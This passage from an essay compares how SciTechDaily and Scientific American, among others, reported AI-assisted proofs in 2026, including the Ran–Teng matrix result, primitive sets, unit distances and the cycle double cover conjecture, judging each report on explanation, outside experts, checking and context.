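But many questions about complex numbers can be restated this way, because every complex number is a point in a plane. If that were enough to make a question geometric, a good deal of algebra would count as geometry. Lemma 4, the slowest part of the VUB proof, was also not geometric, because it compares polynomials and a drawing doesn't help much with it. The unit-distance problem, which an OpenAI model settled in May 2026, is a geometry problem in the usual sense, because Erdős's original question was about distances between points.

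"Geometry" is therefore defensible as a loose description of the answer and the method, but it is the wrong name for the field. The error would be minor in an article that also explained the conjecture. In SciTechDaily's headline and in the reports by Roya News and The Mainstream, however, the word was the only clue to the problem's subject, and it suggested triangles and circles instead of probabilities. "Matrix problem" would have been correct and just as short.

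## How other AI proofs were reported between April and July 2026

In the four months after VUB's press release, Scientific American covered three mathematical results that people had obtained from OpenAI's models. All three were more important than the Ran–Teng theorem, and the magazine explained the problem each time. SciTechDaily never explained the Ran–Teng problem, so the three articles are a useful standard for judging its report.

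### Three problems

Liam Price's Erdős problem, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved in April, is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. For example, 4, 6 and 9 form a primitive set, but 4, 6 and 12 do not, because 4 divides 12. Each number *a* gets the score 1/(*a* log *a*). In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the scores in a primitive set of large numbers add up to at most 1 plus an excess that shrinks to zero as the numbers grow. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives the best previously known limit as about 1.399.

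The method they developed from the model's output starts with a number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime until it reaches 1. For example, the chain might go from 12 to 4 to 2 to 1. Each number in the chain divides the one before it, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of it containing each member therefore add up to at most 1. The remaining step is to set up the process so that its chance of passing through each large number is at least roughly that number's score.

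In May, an unreleased OpenAI model answered another of Erdős's questions, from 1946, about how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart when n dots are drawn on a page. Nine dots in a row give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Three identical triangles with one-unit sides give 18 if they are shifted so that matching corners form tilted triangles that also have one-unit sides. Each dot is then one unit from four others. Erdős believed that for large n the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. The model disproved this by showing that for infinitely many n there are arrangements with at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0.

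GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July. The conjecture is that every network of dots joined by lines has a list of loops that together use each line exactly twice, unless the network has a bridge, meaning a line that is the only connection between two parts.

### Five questions

The table puts the same five questions to Scientific American's three articles and to SciTechDaily's.

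| Does the report … | April: primitive sets | May: unit distances | July: cycle double cover | SciTechDaily: Ran–Teng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explain the problem? | Yes, without the formula | Yes | Yes, with a mistake | No |
| quote mathematicians who took no part? | Two, who had since reworked the proof | Several, whom OpenAI had consulted | Two | No |
| say how anyone checked the proof? | Partly | Yes | Hardly | Partly |
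| describe what people did? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, without the theorem and method they supplied |
| place the result among earlier ones? | Yes | Yes | In general terms | No, apart from "one of the first" |

An explanation marked "yes" in the first row may still contain errors. In April, Scientific American had to correct its description of the score after publication. Its July article, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, still wrongly states that eight well-chosen loops are always enough to cover a network twice. A network of nine triangles that share one corner and otherwise don't touch needs 18, because its only loops are the triangles themselves and each has to appear twice.

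The number eight does occur in the proof. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) explains the proof for advanced undergraduates. The main step assigns each line two of eight labels, so that at every dot each label appears on an even number of lines. The lines with a given label then split into a collection of loops, and every line belongs to two such collections. There are at most eight collections, but each can contain any number of loops. The magazine seems to have mistaken a collection for a single loop.

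The "50-year-old" in its headline is also open to dispute, although it is a fair age for the published conjecture. In *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, Zhang (2026) complains that most media made the same mistake and says the problem is at least 80 years old. He cites a 1987 letter in which the mathematician W. T. Tutte recalled that people had discussed the conjecture long before anyone published it. But Tutte did not date those conversations, and the earliest work he mentioned was his own 1948 paper on special cases.

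SciTechDaily made no mistakes of this kind because it didn't attempt an explanation, which is a poor way to be accurate. The press reports on cycle double covers, however, were specific enough for Zhang and Oum to correct or refine.

### Who was asked, and who checked

Some of the outside experts quoted in the coverage were connected to the work they assessed. In April, Scientific American quoted Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman, who had no part in Price's prompt but had since shortened the proof, as the magazine disclosed. They later wrote the paper on the new method with Price and Barreto. Lichtman, who held the previous record of 1.399, knew the problem as well as anyone, which made him a good judge of the idea but perhaps a less detached judge of its importance.

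He told Scientific American that the raw output was poor, but Physics World quotes a post in which he called the argument "a Book Proof", a reference to Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. The remarks are compatible because he was criticizing the writing and praising the idea. A reader who saw only one of them would get a very different impression of what the model had done.

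Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that OpenAI itself had approached the experts on the unit distance result, and that they had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not its original output. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the experts' own account, with a shorter proof that they checked themselves. One of these experts, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, told the magazine that the model had failed to credit very similar ideas in the literature, which would be malpractice for a person who knew of them.

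The July article is weakest on whether anyone had checked the proof. Scientific American reports that the proof "seems to have settled the question" but doesn't say who had read it. It quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who called the proof surprisingly short, without saying whether he had checked it. Confirmation came from *Beyond the Library* (2026), a paper on translating research mathematics for proof-checking programs, which reports a version of the proof in 5,713 lines of Lean, against 14,831 for the unit distance result. Both versions take a few older theorems as given. SciTechDaily did slightly better than the July article on this one question, because it told readers that the researchers had checked the reasoning, though not that all the named reviewers belonged to the team.

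The April article doesn't mention Lean either. The German technology site heise online does, and Alexeev and colleagues attribute the Lean version to the company Math Inc.

### What people did, and what came before

OpenAI published its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, so Scientific American could describe the human contribution precisely. OpenAI told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel, not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT called most of the prompt "scaffolding" to make the model put in the effort. Verbeken and colleagues also used the word "scaffolding", but for the conjectured boundary and the method for proving it that they had given ChatGPT. The phrase "on its own", which SciTechDaily used for the VUB proof, fits the July proof of the cycle double cover conjecture much better.

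Like SciTechDaily and VUB, Scientific American put its boldest wording at the top of its May article and the qualifications further down. The article opened by saying that a simple query to a "chatbot" had settled the problem, and said only later that the model was an internal one that the public could not use. Alon and colleagues add that the model generated the mathematics in one go and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, another OpenAI tool. Unlike SciTechDaily and VUB, Scientific American gave its readers enough detail to correct the first impression.

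The headlines differ most in how they treat earlier results. Scientific American's July headline acknowledged them by saying that ChatGPT had proved "another" conjecture. In April the magazine had warned that many AI solutions to Erdős problems turned out less original than they looked, and in May it quoted Timothy Gowers's judgement that no earlier AI proof came close to the unit distance result. Physics World noted in a short sentence that language models had solved Erdős problems before. A similar sentence in SciTechDaily's article would have kept readers from taking "for the first time" to cover all of mathematics.

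### How much the comparison can bear

These four articles are a very small, non-random sample. Three come from one magazine and cover results famous enough to attract its reporters. The sample can't show how science journalists usually cover AI proofs or how well SciTechDaily covers other subjects.

Famous problems are also easier to report on. Many mathematicians have an opinion on a problem that has been open for 60 or 80 years, and OpenAI had arranged for several of them to comment in advance. Few people could have commented on the eigenvalues of 4-cycle matrices, although Ran and Teng were two obvious candidates. A specialist reporter with a day or more for interviews will also write a fuller article than someone adapting a press release.

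heise online is a fairer comparison in this respect. Its article on Price's result appears to contain no interviews of its own. The writer worked from Scientific American, posts on X and the forum of Bloom's website, and still answered all five questions, including the random process behind the proof, the Lean check and OpenAI's embarrassment of October 2025. It has flaws. It lists Problem 281 among the January successes without mentioning the older theorems that already implied the answer. Price's remark that he "didn't know what the problem was" became "I don't even know what this problem is", probably on its way into German and back. But it shows that desk work can produce a good report when the sources are good.

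The heise writer had an advantage because another journalist had already done the interviews. SciTechDaily's writer had the press release and the preprint, which SciTechDaily linked to. The preprint states the conjecture, explains what the researchers gave the model, describes the checking and cites earlier AI work on open problems. Four of the five answers were therefore in the preprint, and the writer would have needed to contact someone only for the outside opinion.

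Space was not much of an obstacle either, since a rough statement of the conjecture would have taken one more sentence. SciTechDaily's article has about 450 words, and Scientific American's July report has roughly 650.

None of the four articles reports how often the same approach fails. heise quotes Tao's warning about survivor bias, which arises because people run these models on Erdős problems thousands of times and report only the successes. Price told Scientific American that he occasionally gave the model problems to see what came out. Without a count of the attempts, readers can't tell from a result, famous or obscure, what to expect if they try it themselves.

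### In defence of the short report

Magazines have little reason to assign a reporter to a two-year-old question about 4×4 matrices when they can write about an 80-year-old conjecture. If only specialist reporters covered mathematics, hardly anyone outside the field would have heard of the VUB proof. SciTechDaily brought it to a general audience at little expense, reproduced the researchers' remarks accurately and gave a full reference, so readers could look up the missing details.

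Minor results are also worth reporting because someone who read only about the three famous ones might conclude that mathematicians now type in a problem and wait. The VUB proof took much more steering and repair, which was probably the more typical experience for a researcher with an ordinary subscription in early 2026. A short report could have conveyed this, and SciTechDaily conveyed a little of it by mentioning the seven sessions and human checking. The case for brevity is a good one, but it doesn't justify "for the first time", since "another" is shorter.

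Anyone reading SciTechDaily's undated article now should know of two later results. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line Lean proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).
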